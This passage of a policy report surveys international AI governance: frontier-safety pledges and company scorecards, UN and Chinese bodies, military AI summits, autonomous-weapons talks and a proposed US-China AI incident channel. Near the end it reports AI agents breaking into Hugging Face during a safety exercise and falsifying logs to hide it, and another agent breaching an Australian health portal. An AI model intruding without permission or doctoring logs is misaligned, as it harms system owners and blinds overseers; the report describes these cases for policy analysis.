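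The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, graded the first sixteen signatories on each part of the pledge just after the deadline. It found that six companies had met the commitments in full, four had met them in part and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. No company earned more than a B-minus, because even the published thresholds were vague, according to the group's press release in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

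Others published late. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a policy in December 2025. METR, an American non-profit that tests models, came up with the idea of such policies in 2023, so it has an interest in their success, but its count is easy to check. The paper lists six signatories that had published nothing: Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Of the other two signatories, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

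All three Chinese signatories therefore missed the deadline and still had no published framework ten months later, compared with five of the other seventeen signatories. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) gives the same figures. In a November 2025 scorecard, the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American advocacy group, credited Z.ai with a published framework, but the next edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), listed the framework as unpublished, as METR had. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of China's best-known models, never signed.

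METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve companies' policies, and conditions for halting a model's development in eight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian company, scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores do not simply reflect an impossible standard.

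Stelling and colleagues trace much of the problem to wording. Companies write that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", so outsiders cannot tell whether they have broken their commitments. The researchers acknowledge that they scored the companies' documents, that actual practices may be better or worse, and that another team might have scored some criteria differently.

The Future of Life Institute looked at companies' conduct as well as documents. It gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, across 37 indicators, and gave it to seven outside experts, including Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C-plus. Z.ai and Alibaba received a D-minus, while DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral failed, so the companies with the lowest grades came from China, the United States and Europe. The institute campaigns for tighter control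 of AI, so one would expect its panel to grade strictly.

Its most important finding for the Seoul commitments is that the companies that had done best (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, although the Seoul text has no exception for what competitors do. A company that will pause only if its competitors do is treating the race as a Stag Hunt, a game in which holding back is worthwhile only if the others are likely to do the same.

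Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024. The wording closely resembles that of the Seoul commitments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and the companies promised to test models for severe threats and be open about what the models can do. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, but DeepSeek did not (AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*). Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without releasing the results. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is not a signatory, has published a framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop a release.

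Chinese companies also work under rules that most American companies did not have in 2024. Providers of public AI services must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. These rules deal mainly with content and much less with catastrophic risks. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on interviews around a Shanghai conference in July 2026, concluded that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a regulatory requirement rather than a research priority of their own. Several interviewees blamed American chip controls for leaving them less computing power for safety tests. That may be part of the reason, but companies need very little computing power to write a safety policy.

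Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. According to a 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled that year, to at least twelve. Having a deadline at a summit of heads of government probably helped, and several companies published theirs around the time of the Paris summit. New laws also helped. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects frameworks, and a Californian law in force since January 2026 makes large developers publish one and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Legislators could draw on documents that companies had already written for the summits. The voluntary promise companies made in Seoul has therefore gained some legal force in Europe and California, while China has no equivalent law. Zhang and colleagues,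 most of whom work at Chinese universities, recommend that Beijing adopt one.

### The United Nations route

The UN has set up two bodies under the Global Digital Compact, which its members adopted in 2024. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from every UN region. Bengio co-chairs it with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, so he leads both main international reports on AI. The panel presented its first report in July 2026, warning that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies, because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

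The second body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All 193 member states could take part in its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside companies, academics and campaigners. Some participants in the Brookings discussion saw it as the first real opportunity for governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America to shape AI governance. Others found the talks abstract. The next session is due in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly has not yet authorised any after that, although the scientific panel has a three-year mandate.

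The United States took part without committing to anything. It sent a working-level official, Katie Strickland of the White House science office, who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. Most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States, so without a US commitment the UN can help countries learn about AI and use it but can do little to restrain the leading companies.

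### China's own institutions

China has supported the UN while starting its own initiatives on AI governance. Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, in October 2023, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a list of principles that include governing AI within the UN framework and opposing exclusive groups that hold back other countries' progress. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed an organisation to put such ideas into practice. The *World AI Conference Recap* by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, described the proposal's details and timetable as vague at the time.

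A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters in Shanghai. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan among the founders. The organisation is outside the UN system, which is in tension with China's insistence that the UN should be at the centre, although Guterres attended the signing. Member governments have not yet shown what the organisation will do.

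Xi also offered practical help when he opened the conference the next day. China will set up centres for applying AI with regional groups that include the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and will give 30 countries access to its AI weather-warning system, according to Botswana Daily News' *Xi Calls For Equitable Global AI Governance*. These offers match what governments asked for in the UN consultations. The Henan government's *World AI Conference sends new signals on China's AI development* (2026), an official Chinese account, describes these events as a move from advocating principles to supplying public goods. bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026) describes them as a blow to Washington's leadership. Both can be accurate, because a country that trains another's engineers and supplies its software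 gains influence over the other country's rules.

The United States has not joined the organisation or endorsed Xi's initiative, and is building its own group. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other AI inputs, and the group had 24 signatories after its second summit in June 2026. At that summit the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth. Neither the American nor the Chinese group sets limits on frontier models, and they compete mainly over who supplies the rest of the world. Some governments intend to deal with both. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and became a founding member of the Chinese organisation three weeks later.

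## What have talks among many states on military AI produced?

The general AI summits have mostly not addressed weapons. Since 2023 governments have dealt with military AI at a separate series of summits, through a Political Declaration written by the United States, and at the United Nations. They have agreed on principles for responsible use and, in November 2026, on two more years of work on autonomous weapons, but not on any new binding rules. The United States promoted the military summits and its own declaration until 2025, but the Trump administration has since stopped work on the declaration and has not endorsed the latest summit's text.

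### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023. Governments that endorsed its Call to Action promised to use military AI in line with international law and without undermining international security. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) also announced a Global Commission to clarify what military AI is and how states should govern it. Sterling's *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023) reported complaints from human rights experts that the call was not binding and did not deal with drones that could kill without human intervention. The Call to Action is still the only REAIM text that both the United States and China have endorsed.

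| Summit | Text | Endorsed by | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 to more than 60 states | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 of 96 states | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 states on the day, 45 later | No | No |

*Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), from the Geneva security institute GCSP, gives the lower figure for The Hague, and Reuters gives the higher one. Russia endorsed none of the three texts.

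The Seoul Blueprint has 20 clauses and is more specific. RSIS (2025) highlights its passages on legal reviews of weapons, data handling, and human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the Blueprint, mainly because of the nuclear passage, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Two months later in Lima, however, Xi and Biden affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

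The difference in wording may explain this. Daum News' *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) quotes the Blueprint, which calls for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. "Informing" could cover warning systems and intelligence analysis, which the Lima promise does not. The phrase also repeats, almost word for word, a pledge that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022, so Beijing may have disliked endorsing its rivals' wording. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported that China had already recommended working through the UN when it attended the Hague summit.

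The Pathways to Action, which REAIM (2026) published in full, is the most practical of the three texts. It invites states to review the legality of AI-enabled weapons, test systems before and after fielding them, train the people who operate them, and keep records that investigators can follow after something goes wrong. States should also share information about their policies, and consider naming a senior official for responsible military AI and arranging ways to communicate in a crisis. AI that advises commanders should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", but the degree of human involvement need only be "appropriate" to the circumstances, so each armed force can decide how much is enough.

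Some of the most demanding proposals were left out. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) points out that these include the Global Commission's recommendations for a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear launch decisions, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

Support also fell at A Coruña, where Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, counted 35 endorsements among the 85 countries present. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45. Delegates told Waldersee that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. The first explanation looks stronger, because the Seoul Blueprint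 was also more concrete than the earlier Call to Action and kept about sixty endorsers, even without China. The United States was still leading at Seoul but not at A Coruña.

### The Political Declaration

The US government unveiled its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit and published a revised text that November. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, go through it clause by clause. Shawn Steene is a Pentagon adviser who helped to write it. The endorsing states agreed that they should:

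- make sure their armed forces adopt the principles
- take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of AI lawful
- have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons
- minimise unintended bias
- see that staff take appropriate care in developing and using AI
- let their own defence staff audit the data and design behind each system
- train the people who use AI or approve its use, partly so that they do not trust it too readily
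- give each system a well-defined purpose
- test systems throughout their working lives
- be able to detect failures and switch off a system that misbehaves

The declaration covers weapons but, as Steene and Jenks explain, it applies equally to software that sorts intelligence, recommends promotions or runs the payroll. It is not legally binding, and outsiders can check little because the audits are only for a state's own defence staff. States that endorsed it did promise to release "appropriate information" on how they were carrying it out.

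The measures required little change from the United States. Steene and Jenks trace the senior reviews to a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, and the clause on bias to the Pentagon's existing AI principles. The purpose was to spread American practice to other armed forces, starting with allies.

Thirty-two states had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023 and 47 later that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023). By March 2024 there were 54. Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) describes a meeting of 161 participants from 60 countries, where the endorsers planned three working groups. China and Russia have not endorsed the declaration. Just Security reports that the process stopped after the change of administration in 2025. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January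 2026 calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and its only limit on military AI is "any lawful use". Other endorsers can still follow the ten measures, but they have lost the meetings where they planned to share what they learned.

### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

The only formal negotiation between governments takes place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. States adopted the convention in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Supporters of new rules want to add a protocol on autonomous weapons. A group of governmental experts, open to all 128 parties, has been working on the subject since 2017, after three years of informal meetings.

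Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a person steers them and decides when to fire. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains the worry that whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The Red Cross argues that this makes it hard to obey the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm.

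The parties decide by consensus, so a text passes only if nobody objects. If 127 of them want to negotiate a treaty and one refuses, the chair does not call a vote. The 127 must either weaken the text until the objector accepts it or end without an agreement. The objector can wait, since the law stays as it is in the meantime. The rule is useful because it keeps the main military powers, whose weapons matter most, in the talks.

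Before the review conference of 16–21 November 2026, the expert group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is a day-by-day account of the conference by Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, and it includes reports from closed-door talks. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, opponents had proposed "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument" instead of "protocol".

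On the last night the majority gave up one point after another. In place of a protocol, it accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably become a protocol, and then it gave up that presumption too. At about two in the morning the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were out of the draft. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years.

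Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The secretary-general, however, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The new mandate is a small advance on the earlier one, which was only to prepare elements of an instrument. The experts may also recommend making the instrument a binding protocol, but any party can block that step as well.

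Accounts differ on who was responsible. Løvold blames the United States and Russia. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to Russian opposition. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules and reports that nearly 100 states support them. Consensus makes it hard to assign blame, because a government that dislikes a text can keep quiet while another blocks it.

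Supporters could take the matter to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start treaty talks without the objectors' agreement, but the objectors would not have to join the treaty. The Assembly launched the talks that led to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which had 74 parties in October 2025, none of which has nuclear weapons.

### What China, the United States and Russia would accept

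China has seemed the most open of the three to a ban, but its definition covers very few weapons. In a paper for the Geneva experts in April 2018, it listed five basic characteristics of such weapons. They are lethal, operate without human intervention or control through their entire task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn by themselves, expanding their abilities beyond what people expected.

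Most of the states in Geneva would regard a swarm of drones that searches an area for tanks and attacks them without human approval as an autonomous weapon, even if its operators can call it back. It falls outside the Chinese definition because the operators can stop it and it attacks only tanks. A weapon with all five characteristics in that definition would be useless to a commander, since it might attack its own side. China could therefore support a ban on such weapons without giving up anything its army is likely to want. In 2018 it also favoured banning only their use, which would still let states develop them. In 2022 it called weapons with these five characteristics "unacceptable" and left others open to regulation. It has said that it could support a binding agreement when conditions are ripe.

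The American definition is much wider. The Pentagon's directive includes any weapon that, once activated, picks and attacks its own targets. It does not forbid these weapons, but with some exceptions it requires senior officials to review them before formal development and again before fielding. Successive administrations have held that existing law is enough and have opposed a binding treaty. The Biden administration did promote voluntary standards internationally, but the Trump administration treats them as a threat to American freedom of action.

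Russia also maintains that existing law is enough, and it has resisted even the word "negotiate". Its position is the clearest of the three because Russian delegates object openly. A protocol that adopted China's definition would leave almost every weapon now in development unrestricted, though China's position can look constructive because it names something it would ban. Whether a shared text was binding would matter little until states agreed on which weapons it covered.

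### Votes in the General Assembly

General Assembly resolutions do not bind members, but states have to take a public position and no state has a veto. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes first, and the full Assembly usually confirms its result a few weeks later. The totals shift with attendance. In 2024, five states that had not voted yes in committee did so in the Assembly, which raised the yes vote from 161 to 166, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

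| Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstained | US | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI in general, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Against | Did not oppose |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Against | Abstained |

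Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists the states that opposed or abstained in 2024, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the 2025 results. The first resolution on autonomous weapons won 152 votes in the General Assembly in 2023. In October 2026 the First Committee approved another, with 163 states in favour, that called for negotiating an instrument. The total in favour has barely moved since 2024, so the American change of side matters more than the total. Only about 100 states pressed for binding rules in Geneva a month later, which suggests that many find it easier to support talks than a treaty.

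The Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM, proposed the resolution on military AI in general. It set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that in 2025 the United States objected that the resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global regime with central control over AI.

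No nuclear-armed state voted for Mexico's resolution on nuclear command. Britain, France, Israel and North Korea joined the United States and Russia in opposing it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Several of these governments accept that a person should decide whether to launch. India repeated this in the First Committee in October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). But the resolution demands human control over nuclear "command, control and communications systems" as a whole, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). These include the systems that detect an attack and carry orders, and, as in Seoul, agreement did not extend beyond the final decision.

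The UN's disarmament research body, UNIDIR, set up a centre on AI, peace and security in the summer of 2026. All five major nuclear powers have helped pay for it, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). In October it announced a forum on military AI and voluntary guidelines for the companies that supply it. Its director was vague about what the forum would do, but the list of funders is unusual, given that Washington and Moscow vote against most UN texts on military AI.

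### What the non-binding texts have changed

The clearest effect is a shared vocabulary. Diplomats and officers from dozens of countries now use similar terms to discuss a system's whole life cycle, human judgement, traceability and legal review, and the same ideas appear in documents from the Hague call to the UN resolutions. But after three summits, states have not agreed on what "appropriate" human involvement means, and the Pathways document still invites them to develop shared understandings of what military AI can do.

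Legal reviews are a weaker example of the talks' influence. In a legal review, a state checks that it could use a new weapon lawfully before fielding it. Most states already have this duty under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, so the summit texts mainly repeat it. The Political Declaration goes further by applying legal safeguards to all military AI, including software that only advises. There seems to be no public evidence that these texts led any armed force to start reviewing its systems or to review them differently.

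No one appears to have measured how many national policies the summits produced. The Pentagon updated its directive in January 2023, before the first summit, so the American rules shaped the declaration rather than resulting from it. After the A Coruña summit, Horowitz and Kahn wrote in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that states were deploying AI with "a patchwork of haphazard policies—if any". They still think the summits are worth continuing, because armed forces want to learn from each other how to use AI safely. They suggest that middle powers take over the training work that the United States has dropped.

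The talks have not been shown to affect how wars are fought. Horowitz and Kahn note that new AI tools are already in use in Gaza and Ukraine. Ukraine endorsed both the Seoul and A Coruña texts while fighting a war in which drones are central, but in 2024 it abstained on the Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons. It evidently found it easier to accept principles of responsible use than a step towards rules on the weapons themselves.

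## Would a direct channel for AI incidents work in a crisis?

Governments that cannot agree on rules for AI weapons may still agree to warn each other when something goes wrong. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing promised to set up a channel for AI incidents, though it does not seem to be running yet. The two governments already have several lines for military emergencies, and Beijing has often refused to use them. An AI channel could help after an accident in a calm period, if Chinese officials are allowed to acknowledge a warning without waiting for the top leadership's approval. In a confrontation over Taiwan, Beijing would probably not reply, though a written warning could still be useful to it.

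### The military lines since 1998

*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) explains that Beijing has been more willing to agree to crisis lines than to use them. In January 1998 the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. A secure telephone link between the presidents followed in April. American officials then spent years asking for a line between the two defence establishments before Beijing agreed to the defence telephone link in February 2008. In 2014 the governments concluded two non-binding memoranda, one on advance notice of major military activities and the other on rules for when their ships and aircraft meet.

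The table lists emergencies in which American officials tried to reach their Chinese counterparts.

| Emergency | American attempt | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | President Clinton called President Jiang Zemin | No answer for several days |
| Collision of a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter, 2001 | The US ambassador called the foreign ministry | An answer after 12 hours |
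| Chinese seizure of a US underwater drone, 2016 | Radio messages to the Chinese ship | The crew acknowledged them, then ignored them |
| Chinese fear of a US attack, 2020 | General Mark Milley called his counterpart | The call went through |
| Visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, 2022 | Milley and the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried their counterparts | Neither got through |
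| US shooting down of a Chinese balloon, 2023 | Austin asked for a call on the defence link | Refusal |

The one known success of the crisis lines came after American officials learned that the Chinese army feared a surprise attack before the US presidential election. Milley reportedly told his counterpart, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time" (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). Ruhl points out that most crisis communications are classified, so the lines may have worked more often than outsiders know.

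After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several regular military talks, including the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. UA.News reports that Beijing also suspended the defence hotline, but Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that Beijing never formally suspended it, and that cancelling related talks made it unusable in practice.

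The United States and China agreed in November 2023 to restore contact. Austin spoke to the Chinese defence minister the following April (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*). In November 2024 the minister declined a meeting, the first breakdown in a year according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024). In late 2025 Pete Hegseth met the Chinese minister, Dong Jun, and then announced that the two countries would set up military channels. Freeman and McFarland call such announcements a "longstanding ritual".

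### Why Beijing withholds contact

American officials see a crisis line as safety equipment, largely because of their own history. In 1950 Washington received indirect warnings that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. It did not ask Beijing whether the warnings were serious, and was soon fighting Chinese troops. By contrast, the hotline with Moscow, set up in 1963, carried messages in dozens of tense moments. American officials therefore expect a quick answer to an urgent message, however bad relations are.

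Chinese leaders suspect that a direct line mainly benefits the United States. Beijing wants American ships and aircraft to stop operating close to China, and a line that makes encounters safer lets them keep coming, which is the point of Freeman and McFarland's title. Chinese strategists also write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and an early, calming call would give up that chance. Hu Bo of Peking University adds that the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in military strength, while China is still the weaker side and cannot be as open.

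In a crisis, Chinese officials sometimes don't answer calls because those below the top leadership have little authority to make decisions, and dealing directly with a foreign government may expose them to accusations of foreign influence. They wait until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days.

The calls of 2020 and 2023 fit this account. In 2020 Chinese commanders were afraid, and Milley could reassure them. In 2023 the Americans had already shot the balloon down, and China's defence ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Beijing seems to answer when it has a fear that the caller can dispel.

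Only some of the motives for ignoring a crisis call apply to AI accidents. A warning about a runaway program does not make it easier for American warships to sail near China, and a government whose networks are under attack has good reason to listen. But the chain of command would be just as slow, and the government would still be tempted to use silence as a protest.

### The unsigned memorandum

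Military contact grew in 2026. The crisis communication working group, which dates from 2020, met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. China's defence ministry, in a statement carried by Global Times (2026), counts this as the group's fourth meeting, though UA.News described it as the first. Even by the ministry's count, the group has met less than once a year. While Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen, officers met in Shanghai under the 1998 maritime agreement. They reviewed the year's encounters against the 2014 rules and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

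China proposed the memorandum on crisis communication, and Kommersant reports that Beijing is keener on it than Washington, even though Beijing often leaves calls unanswered. Freeman and McFarland's explanation is that Beijing values the negotiations as a way to repair relations, and has often opened talks about a new line once a crisis was over. The Chinese leadership can therefore want the memorandum without intending to answer calls.

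The Pentagon, the White House and the State Department have not publicly explained why they disagree about the document's scope. Experts cited by Kommersant suggest that existing arrangements suit tactical accidents, such as a collision at sea, but are inadequate for a crisis over Taiwan, Korea or nuclear weapons. A narrow memorandum would be easy to sign but would add little to the 2014 rules. A broad one would cover the worst dangers, but some American officials may fear that it would give Beijing a say over what US forces do near Taiwan.

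By early December neither government appears to have announced a signing. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), published on 3 December, mentions November's report of slow progress but no breakthrough since. The negotiators had been trying to finish before the Shenzhen summit, so the Miami meeting is the next obvious occasion to sign.

An AI error may already have come close to causing the kind of clash that the memorandum is meant to prevent. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at the US special operations command used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？*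 (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, relays this account from CNN, which had four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment.

A Huxiu article suggests that the scandal led to the AI channel, since CNN published its story on 18 September and the New York talks opened two days later. The timing is weak evidence, because the presidents had agreed on an AI dialogue in May and neither government has connected the two. An AI channel would not have stopped the boarding party, because the Americans did not know they were dealing with an AI incident. A call through military or diplomatic channels to ask about the cargo might have helped, if someone in Beijing had answered.

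### What the channel would need

The two governments have not defined what counts as an incident for the AI channel or named an office to receive warnings. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that they also have not publicly explained what would happen after an alert.

The channel needs a threshold for what counts as an incident because AI systems misbehave constantly. Huxiu cites a British organisation, CLTR, that had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems out of control by August 2026, including 306 in July, or about ten a day. Elmgren and Koh would count only sudden events in which an AI system endangers life or property and an urgent, large-scale response is required. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, similarly refers to serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental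 attack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects a lower threshold, with notice whenever an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) gets into computers in either country without permission.

Two real cases show why the choice matters. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Another OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have met Triolo's test because the company is American, but the Australian breach would not have, because the portal was in neither the United States nor China. Elmgren and Koh would probably not have counted either case. It would make sense to set a low threshold for routine notices and a high one for emergency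 alerts, since staff who exchange minor reports every month will know how to handle a grave one.

Agreeing on who applies the test is harder. Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) reports that Washington proposed notices of incidents that could affect national security. According to Huxiu, it is unsettled who decides whether a threat is that serious. The government at fault can keep quiet about anything embarrassing if the decision is its own, but leaving it to the affected government lets that government demand an explanation for every intrusion.

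Under the version Bessent described in his speech of 10 November, each country would give prompt notice of serious incidents involving its own models. A government can do that only once it knows about an incident, which can take months. Australia's health portal was breached in June 2026, but the government learned of it only in September, according to the magazine Information Age. Triolo thinks the United States and China both need domestic rules that make large AI companies report incidents. Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting systems in both countries are underdeveloped, but would set up the channel anyway, because waiting for better systems could take too long.

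Open-weight models complicate the idea of a country's "own" models, because once a Chinese developer has released one, a criminal in a third country can run it without the developer or Beijing knowing. Bessent said of Chinese officials that "they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", according to The News' *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. Governments therefore have to be able to use the channel to ask about incidents as well as to report their own.

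A direct channel also needs someone on duty to answer it. Greer, the US trade representative, has said that most governments have no AI department, so it is unclear whom to call (ABP Live, *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*). Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department and CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, staff the American end, and that the foreign ministry and the internet regulator staff the Chinese end. They prefer civilian agencies because Beijing usually cuts military contacts first. The Treasury secretary and a vice premier for trade currently lead the dialogue instead, but either could delegate the work to a technical office.

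In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published by the IAPS think tank, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings to support the channel. Modelled on those under the 1998 maritime agreement, the meetings would be used to define incidents, exchange routine information, agree on procedures for notices and review each case afterwards. Godek and Elmgren chose the maritime talks as proof that narrow, regular meetings can last, but China cancelled those talks, among others, in 2022. Meetings on the same model could be cancelled too, which is the weakness an AI channel most needs to avoid.

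#### Messages that the other side can trust

Voice calls are a poor choice because AI can now imitate a voice and because a Chinese official may not dare to improvise. Ruhl has proposed a text-only line on which the recipient can acknowledge a message without formally replying. Freeman and McFarland like the idea because a junior official could confirm receipt without committing anyone to anything.

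Text also makes it easier to prove who sent the message. The two offices could exchange public cryptographic keys in person beforehand. The sender would sign each message with its secret key, and the recipient would check the signature with the matching public key. A forged or altered message would fail the check. A valid signature proves only which office sent the message, though, and the message may still be false. The line should also run separately from the public internet, in case the incident has disabled the ordinary network.

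In the first hours the sender will seldom know the cause, and an official who guesses and later has to correct the guess will look dishonest. Elmgren and Koh would limit notices to technical facts and leave blame to other forums. A good first notice would state what has happened and when, what the sender has done about it, what the sender does not know, and when it will write again.

Admitting a fault is risky too. The notice may reveal what a secret model can do, or a weakness that the other side can exploit before anyone repairs it. The recipient may publish the admission, demand compensation or use it to justify sanctions. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information. Beijing wants some consequence for failing to report, but a penalty could apply only to incidents that the other side discovers, and it would give a government that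 had missed the deadline another reason to keep the incident hidden. Elmgren and Koh prefer a voluntary channel with no enforceable duties.

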